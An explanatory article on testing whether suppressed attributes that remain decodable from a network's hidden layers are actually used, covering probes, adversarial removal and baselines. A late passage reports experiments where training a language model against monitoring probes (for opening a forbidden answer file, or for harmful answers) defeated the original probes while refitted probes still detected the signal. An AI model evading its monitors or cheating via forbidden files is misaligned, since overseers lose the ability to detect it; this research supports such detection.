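# Attributes a model was trained to ignore that can still be read from its hidden layers: testing whether the model uses them

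## Suppressed, encoded and used: three different properties

A neural network learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data, including patterns its developers don't want it to use. A bird classifier may come to depend on the water or trees behind the bird, and a résumé screener on signs of the applicant's gender. Several training methods are designed to prevent this. A suppressed attribute is a property of the input, such as an image's background or an author's race, that developers trained the model not to use. Developers who then fit a simple classifier to the network's internal activity often find that it still predicts the suppressed attribute, sometimes almost perfectly. This can mean that the training failed, or that the network retains the information but doesn't use it.

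In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for telling landbirds from waterbirds, the training images mostly show landbirds in land scenes and waterbirds in water scenes. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a harder version with 2,066 training birds whose type always matches the background, so either one predicts the label. For the test, they put each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. After ordinary training on the training images, the pretrained vision network DINOv2 had a worst-group accuracy (the lowest among the four combinations of bird type and background) of 51.6%. Adding a penalty on the output's dependence on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. The penalty acts on a direction inside the network, not on pixels.

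Fel and colleagues also tested whether the background could still be read from the last hidden layer. Under three of the penalties it could, with an AUROC near 1.0. (AUROC is a detector's chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) Under the most accurate penalties, the AUROC fell toward chance. Their detector was a direction computed before training began, not a newly fitted classifier. If anything, this strengthens the first result, because a new linear classifier could have learned the same direction. So two networks can both do well on birds against the wrong background, even if the background can be read from the last layer of only one of them.

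In this experiment, researchers can test whether the background matters without a probe, by comparing the network's answers for the same bird on land and on water. Most suppressed attributes can't be tested this way. For example, there is no dependable way to rewrite a tweet so that only its author's race changes, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

### Encoder, readout and probe

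A trained network can be split after any layer. The part up to and including that layer is the encoder, which turns an input x into a list of numbers h, the hidden activation. The rest is the readout, which turns h into the output. Claims about what a network encodes or uses depend on where the split is. If it is early, the readout contains many layers, which may discard the attribute long before the output.

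A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to frozen hidden activations to predict an attribute. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) define it as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Fitting the probe adjusts only W and b, leaving the network unchanged. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Probes can be placed at many points in the network.

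A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can read an attribute from a layer, which is different from how much information the layer holds about it. By the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about an attribute than the input did. Yet in ResNet-50, an image network, Alain and Bengio found that the error of probes for the object class fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The later layers hold no more information about the class than the earlier ones, but they hold it in a form that a linear classifier can pick out. Even random weights can have some of this effect. In a small, untrained digit classifier, probe error still dropped from 8% to 2%, although no part of the network had learned to use any attribute.

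An attribute is decodable from a layer when a stated class of probe predicts it above the proper baseline. It is used when changing its encoding, with all else held fixed, changes the model's output. Su and Zhang (2026) define three separate properties in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, an audit of a drone-behaviour benchmark. A layer encodes an attribute M, regardless of any probe, if the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Decodability depends on a family of probes and a tolerated error, so M can be decodable from a layer with one family but not with another. The classifier uses M if setting M to one value gives a different distribution of outputs from setting it to another.

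Two short proofs show that these properties are different. In the first, M follows a standard normal distribution and the layer stores only M². This determines the size of M but not its sign, so the best estimate of M is always zero, with a mean squared error of 1, the same as without the layer. The layer therefore encodes M, but no probe can decode it with useful accuracy. In the second, Su and Zhang let the layer store M and an independent variable Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe can recover M exactly, but the classifier doesn't use M, since changing it never changes the output.

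Their definition of use is broader than a probe result requires. It involves setting the attribute M to a new value in the process that generates the input, which covers every route by which M could affect the output. Changing M's encoding at one layer tests only whether the readout depends on what that layer encodes.

### What the two training objectives constrain

An attribution method assigns each part of the input a share in the output, and an attribution penalty is a training loss term that grows with the share of the suppressed attribute. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put it into the loss like this:

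L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term, for "right answers", is ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability ŷ to the correct class k of example n. The middle term, for "right reasons", uses the mask A, a table of zeros and ones in the same shape as the data, where Aₙⱼ = 1 if somebody has marked input number j as irrelevant to example n. At each training step, the software computes the predictions, sums the log-probabilities over the classes, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to every input number, keeps the marked entries, squares them and adds them up. It then differentiates again, this time with respect to the network's weights θ, and adjusts them to reduce the total loss. The coefficient λ₁ sets how much the middle term counts relative to accuracy. Ross and colleagues mostly used λ₁ = 1000,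 which gave the first two terms similar magnitudes. The last term is a routine penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on a toy problem with two classes of 5 × 5 pixel images. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither rule held. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule on every restart. When they used masks to mark the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. They needed masks for about a thousand images, or for only fifty if every training batch included some of the marked ones.

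Ross and colleagues considered removing the inputs marked by the mask, but chose to keep these potentially misleading features and penalize their use, because human marks can be imprecise. The corner pixels therefore still enter the network. The loss limits how much the output responds to small changes in the input, measured at the training examples, and none of its terms involves a hidden layer.

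Adversarial removal works on the representation instead. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, devised the standard version for a different purpose. They had labelled images from one source, for instance synthetic ones, and unlabelled images from another, and they wanted features with the same distribution in both. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, turned the same machinery on the race, gender and age of people who write tweets. Next to the encoder and the readout stands a third component, the adversary, a classifier that receives h and predicts the attribute. Write T for the task loss and D for the adversary's loss. The encoder and readout minimize T − λD while the adversary minimizes D. With learning rate μ, and with θₑ, θᵣ and θₐ for the weights of encoder, readout and adversary,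 the updates are:

θₑ ← θₑ − μ (∂T/∂θₑ − λ ∂D/∂θₑ)

θᵣ ← θᵣ − μ ∂T/∂θᵣ

θₐ ← θₐ − μ ∂D/∂θₐ

The minus sign before λ in the first line is the only departure from ordinary training, and it moves the encoder toward activations on which the adversary does worse. A gradient-reversal layer between h and the adversary lets standard software run all three updates together. This layer leaves h unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass.

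The method works if h does not predict the attribute at all, because a readout that receives only h then cannot depend on the attribute, as Elazar and Goldberg point out. But it is hard to know whether h meets this condition. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the adversary's loss is a fair measure of how similar the groups' activations are only if the adversary is optimal for the current encoder, and the encoder keeps changing. For that reason, Elazar and Goldberg trained a fresh classifier, or refitted probe, on the finished encoder, and it recovered part of the attribute even though the adversary had been at chance.

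A successful probe therefore means something different after each kind of training. After adversarial removal, reading the attribute from the chosen layer or a later one shows that training failed at its immediate goal, whether or not the readout uses what remains. Earlier layers can still encode the attribute strongly, and the objective does not directly discourage the readout from using any attribute information that reaches it. After an input-gradient penalty, a successful probe shows no such failure, because the penalty can be exactly zero however much attribute information the hidden layers contain.

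### Two hidden units

Suppose the hidden activation has two units, h = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ encodes the type of bird and x₂ encodes the background, 0 for land and 1 for water. The readout has weights (1, 0), so the output score is x₁. The gradient of the score with respect to x₂ is zero, and flipping x₂ doesn't change the score, yet a probe with weights (0, 1) reads the background perfectly. If the background pixels don't affect x₁, they can influence the score only through x₂, which has zero weight, so the network fully satisfies the input-gradient penalty. An adversary attached to the same layer would predict the background without error, and its reversed gradients would push the encoder to scramble x₂, even though x₂ already has no effect on the score.

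Adding a steep step to the score makes it x₁ + σ(50(x₂ − 0.5)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. The score's slope in x₂ is 50σ(1 − σ), which is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where the argument of σ is −25 and 25 respectively. Yet flipping x₂ moves the score by about 1, as much as the bird does if x₁ also runs from 0 to 1. The table adds a plain linear dependence for comparison, and a probe reads x₂ perfectly in every row.

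| Output score | Slope in x₂, at 0 and at 1 | Change in score when x₂ flips from 0 to 1 | Integrated gradient for x₂, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + σ(50(x₂ − 0.5)) | about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 | about 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty of Ross and colleagues misses the case in the second row only if the step is inside the score, before the conversion to probabilities. For two classes with probability p = σ(s), the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the score s, so a flat score gives almost no penalty. If σ(50(x₂ − 0.5)) were instead the output probability, the score would be the straight line 50(x₂ − 0.5), which has a slope of 50 everywhere. The penalty on x₂ would then be nearly 2,500 per example, before multiplication by λ₁, and training would quickly remove the dependence. The example also requires x₂ to stay near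 its two extremes, because the slope halfway between them is 12.5 and any training example there would expose the step.

A slope of 50 is contrived, but flat stretches are ordinary in deep networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, because the function has been flat since x = 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

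attribution to xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions to all inputs then add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For the steep step, the path from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 1 crosses the rise, so the integral is σ(25) − σ(−25), which is almost exactly 1. A sum over twenty evenly spaced points gets within two per cent of that value. But the attribution also depends on the baseline. When the example and the baseline have the same background, the factor in front of the integral is zero, so the attribution is zero however strongly the score depends on x₂.

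### From the toy case to trained networks

An experiment by Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, closely matches the first row of the table. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current state, and a linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.00. They then replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from another state and let the network finish its computation. The correlation between the change in output and the change in energy was −0.01. When they trained a new readout on the same frozen layer to give the pendulum's turning point, which depends on its energy, the same replacement produced a correlation of 0.97. The encoder and the probe were identical in the two tests, so the difference came entirely from the readout. Liao and Cao add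 that a layer may store a quantity along several directions, and overwriting only one of them then understates how much the network uses the quantity, because the other copies remain.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers trained on balanced brackets. Probes recovered nesting depth and distance even on inputs unlike the training data, but deleting the directions aligned with those probes had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite earlier neuroscience work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized what they saw.

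These cases show that it is unsafe to infer that a model uses an attribute because a probe can decode it. It is equally unsafe to infer that the model ignores the attribute, since the steep step and the linear sum in the table look just as decodable as the harmless first row. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Amnesic Probing* that a probe can show that information is extractable, but this is not evidence for or against the model's use of it. Someone who successfully probes for a suppressed attribute has learned about the encoder, but still has to find out whether the readout depends on what the probe found.

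## How to measure what is left of the attribute

The readout can depend on a suppressed attribute only if the hidden layer still encodes it, and a probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to establish that. An accuracy of 80% can mean that much of the attribute survived training or that nothing specific to it is left, depending on the probing data and on the same probe's accuracy on other networks.

### Fitting a new probe

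The layers worth examining depend on the training method. After adversarial removal, they are the layer the adversary took as input and those after it. An input-gradient penalty doesn't target a particular layer, so the last hidden layer, which is closest to the output, is a sensible start. Researchers often probe every layer and report the best score, but the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. It is safer to choose the layer on validation data and report its score on a separate test set.

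The researcher then freezes the trained model, runs it on examples with known attribute values and stores the activations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, did this with the language model BERT after training it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models tend to answer "implies" when every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, and debiasing methods discourage this shortcut. To probe for this overlap, Mendelson and Belinkov used all the pairs that had it and an equal number that didn't, so that guessing would score 50%. They fitted a linear probe on 18,542 pairs, with 518 more for validation and 464 for testing.

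The probe has to be refitted, rather than reusing the adversary or direction from training. It also needs to be tested on individuals who don't appear in the fitting set. If tweets by the same person appear in both sets, the probe can learn to predict race by recognizing the person. Fel and colleagues kept each individual bird within one set, and used one image per patient in an experiment on chest X-rays.

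Small test sets also make the result less precise. With 464 pairs and an accuracy near 90%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Retraining the model adds more variation, which Mendelson and Belinkov measured by training every model with five random seeds.

### Networks to compare it with

The same probe should also be run on networks that were never trained to ignore the attribute. The table gives Mendelson and Belinkov's word-overlap results for three such networks and for the debiased model with the highest compression. Higher compression means a probe can learn the attribute from less data.

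| Network | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| Pretrained, before any training on the task | 77.4% | 1.9 |
| Trained on the task without debiasing | 88.8% | 3.2 |
| Trained on the task with debiasing | 93.0% | 4.9 |

The random network shows how much a probe can get from the input and the architecture alone. This is little for word overlap, but for other attributes it can be nearly everything the probe finds. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings. With a baseline this high, a successful probe shows almost nothing about what training put into the layer.

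The pretrained network's score shows how much attribute information the encoder had before it was trained on the task. If the suppressed model scores about the same, training has neither removed that information nor made it easier to read.

Only a comparison with a model trained on the same task without suppression isolates the effect of suppression. Without that comparison, a reader might credit debiasing with the whole rise from 77.4% to 93.0%, although ordinary training on the task accounts for 11.4 of those 15.6 points.

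None of these networks shows what a probe would score if suppression had removed the attribute completely. For a balanced binary attribute, that score is above the 50% expected from guessing whenever the attribute is correlated with the task label.

### The correlation floor

Shortcuts exist because the attribute and the task label tend to go together in the training data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, measure this with the predictive correlation:

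κ = (number of examples on which the label and the attribute agree) / (number of examples)

Both are binary, and κ runs from 0.5, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they always agree. Here are 1,000 examples with κ = 0.8:

| | Attribute present | Attribute absent |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Label 0 | 100 | 400 |

If suppression succeeded completely and the layer encodes only the task label, a probe can still predict "present" whenever the label is 1 and "absent" whenever it is 0, which is right for 800 of the 1,000 examples. The floor for probe accuracy is therefore 80%, not 50%. It is lower if the layer encodes the label imperfectly. For example, if the label can be read correctly 90% of the time and the errors are unrelated to the attribute, the probe scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

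Testing within each label class removes the floor if the score is balanced. Among the 500 examples with label 1, this probe always predicts "present". Its plain accuracy is still 80%, because 400 of them have the attribute. But it is wrong on the other 100, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two attribute values, is 50%. Another way is to draw 100 examples from each cell of the table. The probe is then right on 200 of 400, again 50%, but this discards 600 examples.

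Kumar and colleagues also measure a probe's accuracy on the examples where label and attribute disagree. Their spuriousness score is |1 − A/A\*|, where A is the probe's accuracy on those examples and A\* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples. A clean probe is one fitted on data with a single value of the task label. The probe above gets all of these examples wrong, so its score is 1.

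Balanced data matters for fitting a probe as well as for testing it. Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, puts weight on task features when these line up with the attribute at those examples. This happens even if the attribute's own features separate the classes perfectly, because using the task features widens the margin. A probe fitted to correlated data can therefore fail on balanced data although the attribute is there. The task features also tilt the probe's direction, which causes problems for erasure methods that rely on it. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced the attribute but not its combination with the task label, though they found the same trends when they repeated the probing within each label.

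Probe accuracy at the floor doesn't prove removal either. In an experiment with MNLI, Kumar and colleagues found that probe accuracy after adversarial training levelled off in line with κ rather than at 50%. Perfect removal would produce this result, but they prove that an encoder that keeps the attribute can produce it too.

Fitting a separate probe within each label class can find information that a single probe on pooled, balanced data misses. Suppose a layer has a single unit that stores h = y + 0.3a, where the label y and the attribute a are each 1 or −1. The unit's value is 1.3 or 0.7 when y = 1, and −0.7 or −1.3 when y = −1. By symmetry, a logistic-regression probe fitted to all the examples has its threshold at zero, so its prediction of a always equals y. It scores 80% when a = y in 80% of examples (κ = 0.8) and 50% on balanced data, as if the attribute were gone. But among examples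 with y = 1, the unit is 1.3 when a = 1 and 0.7 when a = −1, so a new probe fitted to that class alone makes no errors.

When κ = 1, the data contain no examples where label and attribute disagree, so no subsample can separate the two. Only new examples can. Fel and colleagues trained on Waterbirds with κ = 1, then put each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and estimated the background direction from these 128 images.

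### A probe that read the format

The source of the data can also stand in for an attribute, as the task label can. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, meant to require deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) respectively. They fitted linear probes for the type of reasoning, which reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, and a probe for the benchmark also scored 100%.

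Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on the remainder scored about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that the original 100% accuracy was no evidence that the model represents types of reasoning. It doesn't show whether the model represents them, because benchmark and reasoning type are the same variable in these data. Subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts also removes any average difference due to reasoning, so a linear probe would have dropped to about chance either way. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave the more informative test, removing only the option count and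 response length, for later work. They also found that accuracy stayed near perfect on the two benchmarks with four options per question, so the number of options wasn't the only cue.

A better design varies the attribute and the suspected confound separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this for probes that seem to detect whether a prompt is part of a test of the model. Benchmark prompts usually share a structured format, so the study used a two-by-two set of datasets and rewrote prompts to separate format from context. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format and failed to generalize across free-form prompts.

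### Control tasks

A probe can also do well because it is flexible enough to learn the task on its own. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing words and memorizing their random tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

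On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Dropout, a common way to restrain such probes, didn't improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6, with an accuracy of 97.2%. The trained and untrained networks, which had barely differed in accuracy, differed more in selectivity. With a linear probe, selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network.

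Most suppressed attributes belong to a whole example, not to a word, so the control needs adapting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by reading only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity in AUROC was positive for all 50 probes, with averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models.

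The same method works for the correlation floor, with the task label in place of position. Shuffling attribute values among examples with the same task label leaves κ unchanged but breaks every other link between the activations and the attribute. A probe fitted to the shuffled values can't do better than the floor, so how much better the real probe does measures the attribute information beyond what can be predicted from the task label.

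*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because the random word task looks nothing like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must always have the same tag in the control task, which a pure memorizer solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This was the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. A layer that encodes word identity makes those labels easier to learn, so control accuracy partly reflects the layer. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing a probe's size than for proving that a layer encodes an attribute.

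### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how much data a probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this by treating the probe as a code. Alice has the activations and the attribute labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

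In the online version of the code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob both fit the same probe to these labels, and she uses it to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the data. They refit on everything sent so far, and the blocks roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their activations)

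K is the number of classes, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe fitted to those labels. Sending all n labels without any probe would cost n log₂ K bits, and compression is the ratio of the two:

C = n log₂ K / L_online

If the probe can learn the attribute from a few examples, every later block takes few bits to encode and C is high. If the probe has to memorize, it may end with the same accuracy, but the early blocks take many bits.

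Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo's embedding layer to predict either real part-of-speech tags or Hewitt and Liang's random ones. A probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but those tags took 302 kilobits to encode, against 173 for the real ones. At this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe configurations, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses the online code to measure description length on text classifiers trained to discard demographic attributes.

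Measuring description length doesn't remove the correlation floor, because task features that predict the attribute also shorten its code. When κ = 0.8, a probe that uses only the task label needs about 0.72 bits per attribute value, so compression can approach 1.39 even if the layer contains nothing specific to the attribute. The probing data still need the same balancing as before.

The absolute values in Mendelson and Belinkov's table may also be too high. In another of their tests, a random network had a compression of 1.4 although the probe's accuracy was only 55.8%. Guessing should give a compression of 1, but it would give 1.44 if the numerator used base-2 logarithms and the denominator natural ones, which may have happened here. In that case, the ranking of the networks would stay the same, but a compression of about 1.4 would mean the probe had found nothing.

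### A ladder of readers

Each of these checks applies to one reader at one layer, and a different reader may give a different result. Fel and colleagues rank readers by how much of the original probe can change, and the table follows their order.

| Reader | What success means | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction, same layer | The old direction still detects the attribute | The attribute may have moved, changed form or gone |
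| Refitted linear probe, same layer | The attribute is linearly decodable, perhaps along a new direction | The attribute may be in a nonlinear form or gone |
| Refitted nonlinear probe, same layer | The layer encodes the attribute, and later layers may be able to unpack it | The attribute is probably gone, if the probe is flexible enough and had enough data |
| New probe at another layer | The network encodes the attribute there | That layer shows no sign of it to this kind of probe |

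They add a fifth level, a separate model that reads the input or output. It can show that the attribute is present in the text or image, but not that the original network encodes it.

A drop in the original probe's performance is the weakest evidence that an attribute has been removed, because a refitted probe may still read it. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles and penalized an internal signal that the model was opening a forbidden file containing the answer. When the training gradient could pass through that signal, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, but a refitted linear probe still reached 0.97 to 0.98. In another experiment, they trained a model against a probe for harmful answers, and the original probe's AUROC ended at 0.30. The probe now tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones, so reversing its direction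 would have given 0.70. Refitted linear probes reached between 0.83 and 0.87.

If a refitted linear probe fails, that is stronger evidence that the attribute is gone, but the attribute may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Suppose a layer has two units, u and v. With the attribute, their values are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and without it they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. The average is (0, 0) in both cases, so logistic regression ends up with zero weights and can only guess. But ReLU(u + v) + ReLU(−u − v) is 2 with the attribute and 0 without it. Two ReLU units in the next layer are therefore enough to make the attribute linearly decodable again.

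Fel and colleagues saw this in a real network when they applied LEACE, an erasure method that makes the average activations with and without an attribute equal, at the ninth block of DINOv2. For the bird's background, the original direction then had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The averages matched, but the activations for land and water still varied along different directions. Later layers made this difference linear, and linear probes recovered within two layers. A linear probe's failure is stronger evidence that the model can't use the attribute when the readout is itself a single linear map, because such a readout can't make that conversion either.

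If a nonlinear probe can't detect the attribute, the attribute is probably absent. Under some of the penalties that Fel and colleagues applied at DINOv2's last layer, even a refitted nonlinear probe could no longer detect the background. They interpret this as erasure, because their probe was more flexible than the readout and should have found anything the readout could. Their argument depends on the probe having had enough data and been trained well. A nonlinear probe that succeeds needs a control task more than a linear probe does, because it can memorize more. It also helps to compare its score with the linear probe's. In the harmfulness experiment, the nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and the difference was about the same in a model trained without the penalty, so there was little sign of a nonlinear code.

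Finding the attribute in an earlier layer is weak evidence of what reaches the readout. Finding it in a later layer, after a probe failed at the examined one, is more informative. It means that either the first probe missed the form in which the examined layer encoded the attribute, or the information reached the later layer by another route. A transformer keeps a separate activation for each word or image patch, and later layers can draw the attribute from positions that the probe never read. Testing other layers does not replace refitting the probes after training. In the harmfulness experiment, the penalty acted at layer 19, but probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward.

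## What can be recovered after adversarial removal

Fitting a new probe after adversarial training directly tests whether the attribute was removed. Elazar and Goldberg ran this test on models trained on tweets and noted that a similar project from the same year had reported only the adversary's accuracy.

### The experiments on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. In the first, an earlier model had guessed each author's race from location and wording, so the labels mark dialect (African-American or Standard American English) as a stand-in for race. The second contained tweets by 436 people whose gender and age range annotators had looked up. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, based on emojis that they had deleted from the text. The other was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after they had deleted the user names. They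 balanced the data for both task label and attribute, so a probe guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a network that processes a tweet word by word and produces a list of 300 numbers. The readout and the adversary each had one hidden layer. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture as the adversary, using the same training and development tweets.

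| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Probe accuracy after adversarial removal | Task accuracy, without and with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

All the adversaries finished training with scores within four points of 50%. For race in the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0% and the refitted probe scored 56.0%.

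These leaks are modest, but chance can't explain even the smallest, because the standard error from sampling 10,000 development tweets is about half a point. A probe that is right on 56% of tweets does only slightly better than a coin toss, whereas a network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9% accuracy. Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over chance for race in the sentiment task, but only about a fifth for gender and age.

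The probe was also a small nonlinear network, so these results don't strictly show that the attributes were linearly decodable. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a mouse's age from its gene activity while an adversary tried to predict sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. Logistic regression, a linear probe, could still recover a considerable amount about these attributes from the trained encoder. Some of that may come from the correlation floor, because attributes such as the source dataset can be correlated with age.

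Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether adversarial training had removed race information only for the tweets the encoder was trained on. They fitted probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest. For race in the sentiment task, the probes reached 62.2% accuracy, higher than on the development tweets, so the adversary had missed a signal in its own training data.

### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

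Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised its weight λ from 1 to as much as 5, and trained up to ten adversaries at once from different random starting weights. The table gives the refitted probe's accuracy, showing the best result where they tried several settings.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
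|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger, best of five sizes | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Heavier, best of λ = 1.5 to 5 | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Every attribute had some setting that reduced the leak, but no setting was best for all three, and none brought recovery accuracy down to 50%. The best results slightly overstate the reduction, since they are the lowest of several noisy scores on the same development tweets. Stronger adversaries also made training unstable. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task.

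The leaks were larger when the attribute was correlated with the task label. Elazar and Goldberg drew 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class from one racial group and 80% of those in the other class from the other group, but still fitted and tested the probe on balanced data. The probe's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with the standard one and 58.6% with five adversaries. Larger adversaries did worse than the standard one, leaving probe accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%.

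### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The adversary's accuracy describes one classifier at one moment, while the encoder is changing to defeat it. A small example shows how the adversary can average about 50% while the attribute remains fully readable. Suppose the hidden activation is a single number h = s·a, where the attribute a is 1 or −1 and training adjusts s. The adversary predicts a from the sign of w·h, and its loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷˢ). It changes w to reduce this loss, and the encoder changes s to increase it. With λ = 1, no main task and very small steps, the two weights move as follows:

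dw/dt = s · σ(−ws)

ds/dt = −w · σ(−ws)

Multiplying the first line by w and the second by s and adding the results gives zero, so w² + s² stays constant and the pair (w, s) circles the origin forever. The adversary is right on every example when w and s have the same sign and wrong on all of them when the signs differ. On a circle of radius 0.5, its accuracy averages about 52% over time. But s is zero only for an instant, twice per lap, and at any other time a refitted probe can read the attribute perfectly.

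*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* reports an experiment in which adversarial training failed to remove binary attributes. The loss penalized the encoder whenever the adversary gave a high probability to the correct attribute value. The encoder learned to make the adversary choose the opposite value, so a new probe could still recover the attribute.

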